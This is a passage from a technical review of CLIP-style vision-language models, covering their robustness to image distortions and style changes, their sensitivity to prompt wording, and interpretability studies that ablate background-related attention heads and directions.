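
*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people on older distortions such as blur, noise and reduced contrast. Several people had classified the same distorted pictures, so agreement between people could serve as a baseline. Xu and colleagues grouped the distortions by how much they reduced human accuracy and excluded those on which people did no better than chance. CLIP and similar vision-language models were the most consistently human-like on both the milder and the harder distortions, but people agreed more with each other than with any family of models. Xu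 and colleagues suggest that language may guide vision-language models towards human-like confusions, though these models had also trained on more varied pictures.

Some LAION-C scores suggest a difference from human vision. At the highest intensity, stickers cover about 92% of the object, yet some models still recognize it. Li and colleagues think the models use the remaining strips of background, much as CLIP recognized a water ouzel from the stream around it. If so, high accuracy on these images would support the correlation account, because the models would be identifying objects from their usual surroundings.

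GPT-4o often made the opposite mistake, naming what the stickers showed and missing the larger picture. It also called a mosaic of a fruit a butterfly because several tiles contained butterflies.

### Training on the distortions

Low scores on LAION-C could mean that the distorted pictures no longer contain enough information to classify them. To check this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on about 336,000 other ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions applied.

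| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

After fine-tuning, average accuracy rose from 57.2% to 87.7%. At the highest intensity of vertical lines, it rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. The pictures still contained the information, but the model needed examples of the distortion to use it. The researchers acknowledge that the fine-tuned model may have learned cues that people would not use, so the gain doesn't necessarily come from better recognition of the objects.

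We can use the fine-tuned score as a ceiling and subtract the 6.25% expected from guessing:

$$\frac{57.2-6.25}{87.7-6.25}\approx 63\%$$

Without any examples of the distortions, the model achieved about 63% of the above-chance accuracy that it reached with them. If the distortions were new to the model, such a high share is hard to explain by coverage alone. The 37% shortfall shows that familiarity still matters a great deal, as it did for sketches and doodles in the retraining experiments.

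The fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 in the human comparison scored 98.6% on the luminance checkerboard, while the average person scored 53.1%. This is the strongest evidence against coverage alone as an explanation, but the model's score may not reflect general features of objects. Li and colleagues suggest that processing an image in patches helps a network handle its light and dark regions separately. If so, the model's design suits this distortion, and the score is weaker evidence of how it would handle others.

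None of these CLIP scores are zero-shot, because all the CLIP models in the main comparison had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, which is also the source of LAION-C's photographs. The models could not have learned what a mosaic or a checkerboard looks like from ordinary ImageNet pictures, but they could have learned which backgrounds go with ImageNet's objects, which would help when stickers hide the object. Fine-tuning could also have hurt their scores, since it greatly lowered CLIP's shape bias on the cue-conflict test. Running the original encoders on LAION-C with text prompts would show which effect is larger.

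The researchers prompted GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro without fine-tuning them. GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 50.2%, both slightly above the average person, and GPT-4o scored 80.1% on the checkerboard distortion. These results suggest that strong performance on unusual distortions doesn't depend on ImageNet fine-tuning, but OpenAI and Google have not disclosed the models' training data, so outsiders can't check which distortions were new to them.

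## Tests that change the words in the prompt or the image

A zero-shot classifier is built partly from the words in its prompt, so changing "cash machine" to "ATM" could improve CLIP's accuracy. Its mistakes can therefore come from the prompt as well as the image. The prompt may be ambiguous, differ in wording from the captions CLIP trained on, or match an incidental cue in the image. Only mistakes from incidental cues are direct evidence that CLIP's visual features fail to carry over to new domains.

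### How the prompt sets the boundary between classes

Let $v$ be the vector of an image and $t_a$ and $t_b$ the prompt vectors of two classes, all with length one. CLIP prefers class $a$ to class $b$ when

$$v\cdot(t_a-t_b)>0$$

The boundary between the classes consists of all image vectors at right angles to $t_a-t_b$, so the prompts alone determine it. OpenAI's paper *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes the text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier. Rewording the prompts therefore produces a new classifier for the same image vectors.

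Bare class names made poor prompts for CLIP because its training captions were rarely a single word. The template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the vectors of 80 templates added another 3.5. Over 36 datasets, better prompts and averaging gained almost 5 points, about as much as using four times the computing power. The researchers also tailored templates to particular tests, adding "a type of pet" for pet breeds and "a satellite photo of" for satellite images. According to *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (Menon and Vondrick, 2022), the 80 templates were designed by hand for ImageNet over a year, so CLIP's ImageNet score partly reflects the designers' knowledge of the test.

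Some prompt templates name a style. *Learning Generalizable Prompt for CLIP with Class Similarity Knowledge* (2025) lists "art of the", "a origami" and "in a video game" among the usual ones. Such wording, like a drawn style in the image, can change CLIP's answers only if it affects some classes more than others.

CLIP can recognize many drawings even when the prompt names the wrong style. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) correctly classified 66.0% of the renditions in ImageNet-R with prompts that called each one a photo. CLIP's ability to match images to finer style words seems limited, since *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) reports only moderate success at matching artworks to prompts of the form "an artwork in [style] style". Neither result measures how much the right style word would help,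 which would require scoring the same sketches with both "a photo of a" and "a sketch of a".

### Descriptions and random words

Menon and Vondrick tried to make CLIP look for particular visual features. They asked the language model GPT-3 how to recognize each class in a photo, then wrote one prompt for each feature, such as a tiger's stripes or claws. If $D(c)$ is the list of descriptions for class $c$ and $\phi(d,x)$ measures how well description $d$ matches image $x$, the score of the class is the average match:

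$$s(c,x)=\frac{1}{|D(c)|}\sum_{d\in D(c)}\phi(d,x)$$

With ViT-B/32, ImageNet accuracy rose from 58.5% for the bare class name to 63.0%. This suggested that CLIP could use the described features.

Roth and colleagues tested that idea by replacing the descriptions with nonsense. Their prompts ended in random words, as in "A photo of a waffle, which has foot loud", or in random characters such as "jmhj, !J#m". For each class, they averaged 30 of these prompts. The table gives ViT-B/32's average accuracy over eight datasets.

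| Text added to "A photo of a {class}" | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.56% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| The same random set of GPT-3 descriptions for every class | 58.16% |
| Descriptions of a different class | 55.03% |

For two other encoders, the real descriptions beat the nonsense ones by only 0.2 and 0.6 points. Most of the gain from descriptions therefore seems to come from averaging over varied wordings, so it is poor evidence that CLIP checks for features such as stripes and claws. The gain was also smaller than it first appeared, because Menon and Vondrick's baseline was the bare class name. When Roth and colleagues used "A photo of a" in both the baseline and the description prompts, descriptions raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.1 points instead of 4.5.

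The meaning of the words still affects CLIP's answers, even though real descriptions and nonsense gave similar average accuracy. Descriptions of the wrong class lowered accuracy below that of the plain prompt, and real descriptions changed more individual answers than nonsense did.

The meaning of a description matters most when CLIP did not learn the name in training, because random words cannot supply what the thing looks like. Menon and Vondrick used CLIP to search for pictures of Wordle, a word game that became popular after CLIP's training, and of the Ever Given, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021. With descriptions, all the test pictures appeared among the top ten results. With the names alone, CLIP found none of the Wordle pictures and only 10% of the ship pictures.

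Even when adding a relevant word to a prompt raises accuracy a lot, the gain may have little to do with the word's meaning. Roth and colleagues added a general category to each prompt, as in "A photo of a food: a peking duck". On satellite images, adding "land use" raised accuracy from 40.8% to 48.9%, but adding "food" also raised it, to 47.8%. On pet breeds, however, adding "breed" raised accuracy, while each of the four unsuitable categories lowered it.

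Nonsense in the prompts also raised accuracy on drawings, from 66.0% to 67.3% on ImageNet-R and from 40.7% to 42.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. So when a new set of templates raises accuracy on drawings, that is weak evidence that the templates' style words caused the gain.

### Questions with more than one answer

ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. If both prompts use only that word, $t_a-t_b$ is zero and there is no boundary between the classes, however good the image encoder is. *Semantically-Prompted Language Models Improve Visual Descriptions* (2023) reports accuracies of 0% for the machine and 46% for the bird with basic prompts. With generated descriptions that made clear which crane each prompt meant, accuracy rose to 76% for the machine and 78% for the bird.

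Other names are ambiguous only out of context. In a test of pet breeds, "boxer" means a dog, but if the prompt doesn't mention pets, the text encoder may represent an athlete instead. These mistakes aren't evidence against domain generality, because a model with perfectly general visual features would make them too.

### Wording that captions seldom use

A prompt that is clear to a person can still work badly because it doesn't look like a caption. *Hyper3-CLIP* (2026) reports an extreme example: on one of its food, bird and flower datasets, the model scored 3.26% with a terse template in the style of "flowers : {}." and 42.11% with photo templates. Its developers suspect that the model did poorly with terse class names because they had trained its text encoder on longer phrases.

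Class names, like prompt templates, can be unfamiliar to a model. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports that zero-shot CLIP reached 3% accuracy on wildlife photographs labelled with scientific names such as *Cristidiscoidea*. Replacing the names with visual words chosen from a few pictures of each class raised accuracy only to 7.25%. Unfamiliar names may not have been the only obstacle, but the available words also suited wildlife poorly because most described people.

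Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, looked for the wording that models match most strongly to pictures. They trained a language model to write descriptions of a class, rewarding it for a high average cosine similarity with pictures of that class. Across seven CLIP-type models and six datasets, the new descriptions gave higher accuracy than the 80 standard templates in 33 of the 42 cases. But many of the descriptions contained no information about the class, as in "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by its name. For OpenAI's CLIP on flowers, 45% of the descriptions contained no such information, and 64% of the rest gave only facts that are not about appearance, such as where the plant grows.

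These phrases show the influence of web captions, but they are weak evidence about how CLIP tells one flower from another, because the reward did not compare classes. "Click to enlarge" may raise the cosine similarity with almost any web photograph, and a phrase that raises it equally for every class does not change which class CLIP picks. The higher accuracy could come from averaging over varied prompts, as it did with random words.

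Small changes in wording can also reorder search results. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, 2025), seven CLIP-type models ranked about a million video frames for 190 search queries. Synonyms and paraphrases left very little overlap between the old and new top results. Even adding a period to the end of a query changed the ranking. Shuffling a query's keywords changed the rankings less than reducing the query to keywords did, so the rankings seem to depend more on which words appear than on their order.

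Tran and Rossetto measured whether the results changed, not whether they got worse. If a thousand frames show a dog on a beach, two searches can return completely different top tens that are both correct. *SynCLIP* (2026) measured accuracy. It tested CLIP-based detectors, which have to find and name objects in a picture, after replacing the class names with synonyms. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. Here, a predicted box must overlap the true one by at least half to count as correct.

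| Detector | New classes, usual name | New classes, synonym | Training classes, usual name | Training classes, synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPSelf | 37.6 | 28.8 | 54.9 | 48.3 |
| DeCLIP | 41.0 | 31.5 | 50.9 | 48.7 |
| SynCLIP | 43.6 | 39.2 | 51.8 | 51.2 |

Using synonyms in the prompt lowered the two older detectors' scores on new classes by about 9 points, or a quarter. SynCLIP, which was trained to treat synonyms alike, lost half as much. At least part of this sensitivity therefore comes from training and isn't a fixed limit of CLIP-type models.

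Sensitivity to caption habits fits the coverage account, applied to text instead of images. It does not show that the image encoder relies on the wrong features. But new domains often come with new names, as in the microscopy tests, and Son and colleagues found that unfamiliar class names predicted losses after fine-tuning far better than unfamiliar pictures did. A zero-shot classifier depends on both encoders, so general visual features are not enough if the text encoder can't interpret the class names.

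### Tracing a mistake to parts of the image vector

To separate problems with words from problems with visual cues, researchers need to know what in a picture produced the wrong match. *From What to How* provides a method for this. Its researchers first broke down the output of CLIP's last transformer block with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few components from a large set:

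$$x\approx\sum_j a_j v_j+b$$

Each $v_j$ is a fixed direction, $a_j$ is how strongly the picture activates it, and $b$ is a constant. The researchers trained autoencoders with 30,000 components on ImageNet photographs and allowed only 64 to be active at once. They interpreted components by looking at the pictures that activated them most. Some components responded to things outside ImageNet's classes, such as clip art, watermarks or car logos.

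The next step measures how much each component contributed to a match. If $y(x,t)$ is the cosine between the image and the prompt, the contribution of component $j$ is the amount by which the cosine would fall without it:

$$R_j=y(x,t)-y(x,t)\big|_{a_j=0}\approx a_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

If a picture has a cosine of 0.30 with the prompt "crane", and the cosine would be 0.26 without a component for construction machinery, that component contributes 0.04. The approximation on the right estimates the contributions of all components at once. As a check, the researchers set the components with the largest contributions to zero, and the cosine fell much faster than when they removed active components at random.

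To find mistakes, they calculated each component's usual contribution on about 200 true pictures of every ImageNet class. They then took pictures of other things that still matched the class name well, and looked for components that contributed far more than usual:

$$z=\frac{R_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}>3$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the component's contribution on true pictures. A machinery component contributes little to the match between a bird and the word "crane", so its contribution is unusually large when a picture of a building site matches the same word. The researchers reviewed the flagged components by hand and sorted the failures into four kinds.

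They used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well a model separated true pictures of a class from misleading ones. The AUC is the chance that a random true picture scores higher than a random misleading one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows how the AUC changed with better prompts. The "full name" is ImageNet's complete class name, which often adds alternatives after a comma, while the baseline prompt used only the part before the comma.

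| Kind of failure | Cases | Templates | Full name | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words with two meanings, such as "crane" | 76 | +0.020 | +0.135 | +0.151 |
| Compound names, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | −0.001 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
| Text written in the image | 21 | +0.063 | +0.068 | +0.117 |
| Spurious visual cues | 57 | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

The standard errors are about 0.01 for spurious cues and 0.02 to 0.04 for the rest. Fuller names clearly helped with double meanings, but templates alone did not. Compound names improved less. A picture can match half of a name like "Egyptian cat" without showing the animal, and a longer prompt only partly prevents this.

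CLIP can read text in an image, so a written word may match a prompt better than the object does. The only picture of the Ever Given that CLIP found by name had the name painted on the ship. The researchers think longer prompts help because a short written word then matches a smaller part of the prompt. Relying on a written name counts against the invariance account, even though the same word works on a photograph and on a cartoon, because the name isn't a feature of the object.

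### Comparison with linear classifiers

The researchers also trained linear classifiers on the same image vectors, using ImageNet labels instead of prompts. CLIP with prompts did better than these classifiers on spurious cues, but not on ambiguous names or text in images.

How the researchers chose the cases affects both results. They found the ambiguous names among the mistakes of a prompt-based CLIP model. A linear classifier never receives the word "crane", so it can't confuse the two meanings. The spurious cues include 50 that earlier researchers had found in ImageNet. Training a classifier on ImageNet labels encourages it to learn those cues, whereas prompting CLIP does not. If the 57 spurious cases include those 50, which the paper leaves unclear, the new method found only seven. The comparison shows that the two kinds of classifier have different weaknesses, but it doesn't establish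 how often either fails in ordinary use.

Larger CLIP models did better on both misleading and ordinary pictures, but the same problems remained. The largest model had also trained on another web collection, so its size may not be the only reason it did better.

A linear classifier can pick up a cue from CLIP's vectors. Researchers trained one to recognize melanoma, a skin cancer, on vectors from a CLIP model adapted to skin images. When they added red to the pictures, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other pictures. The classifier had evidently learned to treat redness as a sign that a picture did not show melanoma. The researchers then trained a second classifier while randomly varying the redness in the vectors. Adding red to the pictures lowered this classifier's accuracy on melanomas by about 5 points instead of 21. They changed only the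 classifier, not the image encoder, as OpenAI's researchers did when they adapted CLIP to ImageNet.

### Cues that better wording does not remove

*From What to How* found that neither templates nor full class names helped with spurious visual cues. We would expect this if the fault lies in what CLIP associates with a class and not in the wording of the prompt. If CLIP matches "fireboat" to the sea, the sea is still in the image when the prompt names the boat more clearly. The match weakens in a new domain where the sea is missing, so this kind of dependence does count against domain generality. Color can act in a similar way. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* shows that CLIP labels unusually colored fruit as whichever class matches the color.

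A prompt can also strengthen a visual shortcut by naming it. In *Black Sheep in the Herd*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined the descriptions that two methods use when fine-tuning CLIP. About 6% of the descriptions named something that often accompanies the object but isn't part of it, such as trees for a mountain bike. For fireboats, "sea" and "lake" were among the descriptions that most influenced the predictions.

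Removing these descriptions raised average accuracy on classes absent from fine-tuning from 65.3% to 67.7% for one method and from 66.1% to 67.7% for the other. On the classes used in fine-tuning, accuracy rose by less than half a point. This pattern is consistent with a shortcut that works on familiar classes but causes errors on new ones. However, Tian and colleagues did not report the effect of removing the same number of ordinary descriptions, so some of the gain might come from shorter lists.

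Menon and Vondrick also changed a cue by editing the description of a category. GPT-3's description of a wedding included a groom in a tuxedo, and CLIP did poorly on pictures of weddings from other cultures. When they added clothes such as dashikis and kimonos to the description, accuracy on those pictures improved significantly. Rewording can reduce some visual biases, but someone first has to know which cue is causing the errors.

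## Studies of the features inside the models

Two models can be equally accurate at recognizing dogs in photographs and sketches but use different features to do it. One may have a single dog feature that responds to a muzzle and ears in any medium. The other may have separate features for photographed and sketched dogs, both linked to the word "dog". Test scores cannot be used to distinguish these models as long as the training data contain dogs in both styles. The difference matters when a familiar object appears in a style missing from its training images, because only a shared feature would still respond to it.

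### Information a model contains and information it uses

Lyou and colleagues found that CLIP's image vectors contain a lot of information about style. One way to detect such information is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell sketches from photographs using only the vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain information that distinguishes the two styles.

A probe could identify an image's style perfectly from CLIP's features even if the style never changed CLIP's answer. Style affects the choice between two classes only if it matches one class's prompt better than the other's, whereas a probe doesn't depend on the prompts. The same is true of the background.

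To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to remove it and check whether the answers change. *From What to How* did this for single components of CLIP's image vectors. The parts of these vectors aren't labelled, so researchers first have to find the part that carries the background or the style.

### Features and circuits shared between styles

Kempf and colleagues compared how their models process the same objects in different styles. For the models based on the web collection CC12M, they used sparse autoencoders to split each final image vector into components. For each held-out class, they counted how many of the most important components were the same in two styles.

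For clip art, adding the other styles to the training photographs raised this overlap by 7.1 percentage points and accuracy on the held-out classes by 6.5 points. For sketches, the increases were 4.1 and 2.9 points. When the training data also included the tested style for the other 330 classes, accuracy rose more, by 9.1 points for clip art and 3.4 for sketches over the photograph-only model, but the overlap rose slightly less, by 6.9 and 3.4 points. Models that generalized better than the photograph-only model shared more features, but more sharing did not always mean higher accuracy.

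The final vectors also did not explain the poor results on Quickdraw doodles. Captions that never named the style had brought doodles closer to other pictures in the final layer but had not helped the model recognize the held-out objects. Kempf and colleagues therefore examined the model's earlier layers.

Their first measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the relations between classes. For each style, they averaged the vectors of each class and made a table of the similarities between all pairs of classes. If $K$ is the table for sketches and $L$ the table for doodles,

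$$\text{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\;\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how much two tables vary together, so CKA is similar to a correlation. It is high if, for example, penguins are closer to lions than to pizzas in both styles. Adding the same "doodle" component to every doodle vector would not lower it. A low CKA means that the classes relate to each other differently in the two styles. A high CKA is less informative because it does not prove that the styles share features. It would be 1 even if every doodle vector were a rotated copy of the matching sketch vector.

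The other measures compare circuits. A circuit here consists of the neurons that matter most for recognizing one class in one style, together with their strongest connections. Kempf and colleagues estimated how much the score $z_c$ for class $c$ would change if they set the activation $a_n$ of neuron $n$ to zero:

$$\text{IE}_n=z_c(x\mid a_n=0)-z_c(x)$$

For each circuit, they kept the most important 10% of neurons in each layer and the three strongest inputs to each of these neurons. They then compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If each circuit has 100 of a layer's 1,000 neurons and the two share 40, the index is 40/160, or 0.25. Two random sets of that size would share about 10 neurons and have an index of about 0.05.

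The Jaccard index ignores connections between neurons, so the researchers also used the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, a measure from graph theory. It gives each neuron a label, extends the label with those of connected neurons, and repeats. Circuits that share more of these extended labels score higher, and identical circuits score 1. The table gives each style's average similarity to the others.

| Style | All classes | The 15 held-out classes |
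|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 0.281 | 0.278 |
| Photographs | 0.273 | 0.272 |
| Sketches | 0.273 | 0.275 |
| Paintings | 0.266 | 0.274 |
| Infographics | 0.246 | 0.258 |
| Quickdraw doodles | 0.218 | 0.211 |

Doodles were the least similar style on all three measures. Kempf and colleagues conclude that a model can generalize only if its intermediate layers share features and circuits between styles, and that similar final vectors are not enough.

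The model recognized 46.2% of doodles from the 330 classes it had seen as doodles and 0.7% from the held-out classes, but circuit similarity was about equally low for both groups. It had apparently learned to recognize familiar doodles with partly separate circuits, which were of little use for doodles from new classes.

The comparison with sketches is less direct because this model had trained on sketches of all 345 classes and lacked only doodles of the held-out classes. Its sketch circuits show how it processes a familiar style, not how a model succeeds on a style it has never seen. The evidence that shared processing causes generalization is also weak, because it comes mainly from one style on which the model failed. A stronger test would train the intermediate layers to process doodles and other pictures alike, then check whether accuracy on the held-out doodles rises.

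### Removing attention heads tied to the background

Researchers have run more direct tests of use with backgrounds. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, took advantage of the way a vision transformer builds its output. Each layer contains several attention heads, which collect information from the image's patches and add it to a running total. The final image vector is therefore a sum,

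$$v(x)=\sum_{l,h}c_{l,h}(x)+r(x)$$

where $c_{l,h}$ is the direct contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $r$ is everything else. To remove a head's contribution, the researchers replaced it with its average over many images. The head then adds the same vector to every picture and can't help to distinguish water from land.

Most of the direct contributions came from the last four attention layers, which have 64 heads in the ViT-L/14 model. To find out what each head does, Gandelsman and colleagues compared its outputs with the text vectors of 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. Their algorithm, TextSpan, picks the description that accounts for the most variation in a head's output, subtracts that variation, and repeats. One head's top descriptions were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval. The top descriptions for other heads concerned colors, numbers of objects,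 or places such as "urban subway station".

The researchers then removed the heads they had labelled as responsible for locations and tested the models on Waterbirds, where birds appear on matching and mismatched backgrounds. As a control, they removed ten random heads five times and kept the best result. All the models had trained on LAION's 2 billion pairs. The first three columns of scores give worst-group accuracy.

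| Model | Original | Best random removal | Location heads removed | Overall accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% | 76.7% → 83.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% | 73.1% → 84.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% | 77.0% → 84.1% |

The location heads helped more than the best random choice in every model, but the advantage was 15 points for ViT-L/14 and only 5 or 6 for the other two. The results for each group give a clearer picture of what changed in ViT-L/14:

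| Bird and background | Original | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% |
| Landbird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% |

Accuracy on the mismatched backgrounds rose after the removal, so information from these heads must have caused some of the original model's errors. This supports the correlation account. But the vector also contained information about the birds themselves. After the removal, the model correctly classified about three quarters of the birds on mismatched backgrounds, where any remaining use of the background should lower accuracy. A general preference for one label cannot explain this result, because accuracy was well above 50% for both kinds of bird.

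The edit removed only about half of the background's effect. The gap between landbirds on land and on water shrank from 47 points to 22, and the gap for waterbirds shrank from 27 to 14. Other heads may carry background information too. Gandelsman and colleagues also removed only the direct contributions, so later layers still received the location heads' output.

Worst-group accuracy can also be low for reasons other than the background. After the edit, ViT-H/14 recognized only 62.3% of waterbirds on water, compared with 98.0% of landbirds on land. The model seems to favor the label "landbird" in general, and removing the background does not correct that.

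### Removing single directions

A head may carry useful information along with the background, so removing all of it can be wasteful. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, introduced a method called SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads) that divides each head into smaller parts. It needs no images, because it works on the head's weights. The matrix that determines what a head passes on can be written as

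$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The head detects information along the direction $u_i$ and adds a corresponding amount of the direction $v_i$ to the running total. The singular value $\sigma_i$ scales this amount, so setting it to zero removes the contribution. Each head in ViT-L/14 has 64 such pairs of directions, so the last four layers have 4,096 pairs.

SITH describes each output direction as a weighted mixture of a few words and phrases from ConceptNet, a database of common concepts. It selects them one at a time, favoring those that match the part of the direction not yet explained and that are similar to the ones already selected. For one direction it selected "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter", and for another it selected several kinds of red.

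A language model then judged which directions concerned the background, and Gentile and colleagues set the singular values of those directions to zero. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, and overall accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered worst-group accuracy to 45.1% on average, so the gain depended on which directions they removed.

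For comparison, Gentile and colleagues also removed whole heads, setting their contributions to zero instead of to their average. This got 68.0%, 2.6 points less than the finer edit, which they see as an advantage of the finer edit. But Gandelsman and colleagues had reported 72.9% for removing heads, higher than both figures, so the advantage may depend on how researchers remove a head. Both teams agree that background information lowered this model's accuracy on mismatched pictures, and that much of the information about the birds remained after the background information was removed.

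### How reliable the labels are

Both methods depend on labels for parts of the network, which come from other models and from CLIP itself. Gandelsman and colleagues assigned the heads' roles by hand, using descriptions written by ChatGPT, and found no clear role for some heads. SITH is designed to favor phrases that go together, so a coherent list is weak evidence that a direction has only one meaning. One of its lists combines "ocean beach" and "surf culture" with "southern california", which could describe a kind of scenery, a place or both.

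Naming directions with CLIP's text encoder creates another problem for research on spurious features. If CLIP associates ducks with lakes, a direction that partly represents ducks may be named "lake". Removing that direction would also remove information about the bird. The higher accuracy for waterbirds on land suggests that this was not the main effect, but the Waterbirds dataset has only two labels, so a model could lose the details that distinguish duck species and still do well.

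Waterbirds is also unusually favorable to this kind of edit because the bird and background conflict in half of its combinations. When Gentile and colleagues strengthened directions relevant to flowers, aircraft or textures and weakened the rest, accuracy on the corresponding tests rose by at most 1 point. Gentile's and Gandelsman's teams both studied CLIP's vision transformers, so their results do not show whether multimodal chat models use background information in the same way.

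The Waterbirds edits concern backgrounds, not drawing styles. An equivalent test of style would remove the directions that represent "sketch" or "painting" and measure accuracy on drawings. If accuracy rose, that would mean the style information had been causing errors. If it stayed the same, the model might represent style without using it to choose between classes.

### Representing style in order to ignore it

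A model may need to recognize that a picture shows a lake, even if the lake should not affect which bird it names. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) uses Waterbirds to separate the parts of the network that represent the background from the parts that link the background to a kind of bird. It found the first group by changing the task from naming the bird to naming the background. The parts that carried the link responded to both the bird and its surroundings. Removing whole heads by their TextSpan labels would erase the model's representation of the background along with the link.

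Fine-tuning may mainly change the weight a model gives its existing features, rather than the features themselves. Gentile and colleagues drew this conclusion after fine-tuning CLIP on flowers, pets and birds and finding that the heads' output directions stayed very similar. The small changes mostly matched the new subject, with phrases such as "alpine flowers" for the flower dataset.

Son and colleagues argue that a model has to represent style well before it can learn to ignore it. A plausible reason is that white fur is evidence for a polar bear in a photograph, but a white body in a pencil drawing may just be blank paper. A network that can distinguish drawings from photographs can give color less weight in drawings.

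To test the argument, they added a second output to CLIP's image encoder and trained it to match descriptions of style. They used 4,096 generated images in 512 styles, made from prompts that named no object class. The training also penalized correlations between the style output and the usual classification output. They wanted the encoder to represent style but the classification output to ignore it.

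The table gives average accuracy over their 33 datasets. All the models started from the CLIP model from which Son and colleagues had tried to erase DomainNet, and were fine-tuned on ImageNet and captioned web images.

| Fine-tuning method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.0% |
| Training the whole image encoder to hide style | 47.5% |
| Style training for the image encoder | 49.1% |
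| Style training for the image encoder, with separation | 50.8% |
| Style training for both encoders | 49.0% |
| Style training for both encoders, with separation | 52.1% |

Forcing the whole encoder to discard style hurt performance, and training it to represent style made almost no difference unless the training also separated style from classification. With that separation, extending the style training to the text encoder added another 1.3 points. These results support combining style training with separation, as Son and colleagues propose. They don't show that a model must represent style first, because the comparison lacks a version with the separation penalty but no style training.

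The harm from hiding style is also hard to interpret, because this kind of training can damage other features, as the unlearning experiment showed. The separation penalty does not guarantee that the classification output is free of style either. It compares each entry of one vector only with the matching entry of the other, so style information could remain in a different arrangement.

Kempf and colleagues' doodle experiment offers some independent support. When half the captions for DomainNet's images named the style, the model recognized 50.7% of doodles from the familiar classes, compared with 46.2% when none did. Learning to identify doodles as doodles evidently did not stop the model from recognizing what they showed, and may have helped. But accuracy on the held-out classes was close to zero either way, so representing the style was not enough for the model to recognize those objects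 in it.

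## What theory says about learning from captions

CLIP did better on Waterbirds after researchers removed background information from its vectors. On ordinary pictures, however, even the best possible classifier uses the background. Several teams have used mathematical models to study when training on captions makes a classifier rely less on such cues. These models are much simpler than CLIP, so the value of each result depends on how well its assumptions fit web data.

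### Why the best classifier uses the background

In an invented example, half the pictures in a collection show polar bears and half show other animals. Snow appears behind 95% of the bears and 5% of the other animals, and the rest stand on grass. Snow is therefore 19 times as likely behind a polar bear as behind another animal, and the reverse is true of grass.

Suppose the animal's own features favor a polar bear by 9 to 1. If these features are independent of the background for each kind of animal, the odds from the features and the background multiply. On snow, the odds of a polar bear are 9 × 19 = 171 to 1. On grass, they are 9 / 19 ≈ 0.47 to 1.

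| Evidence from the animal | Probability of a bear, ignoring the background | On snow | On grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 99.4% | 32% |
| 99 to 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 84% |

The 32% is correct for this collection because most animals with these features on grass are not polar bears. It becomes a problem only when the classifier is used where polar bears often stand on grass. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) make the more general point that the best classifier for a dataset uses every informative feature, including those whose link to the label may change elsewhere.

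In the second row, the classifier is better at recognizing the animal but gives snow the same weight as before, yet the gap between snow and grass shrinks from 67 points to 16. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped using a cue, which is one reason to compare odds as well as points on CounterAnimal.

### When the contrastive loss follows the background

Two teams studied CLIP's training with nearly the same mathematical model and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues argue that CLIP's objective offers no additional robustness, while Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, prove that it can improve robustness.

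In the shared model, a picture belongs to one of two classes, $y=+1$ or $y=-1$, and has one of two backgrounds, $a=+1$ or $a=-1$. Two numbers describe the picture:

$$z_{\text{obj}}=y+\text{noise with variance }\sigma^2,\qquad z_{\text{bg}}=\mu a+\text{a little noise}$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much objects of the same class differ, and $\mu$ is the strength of the background relative to the object. The background matches the class with probability $p$ close to 1 in training and with probability 1/2 in the test.

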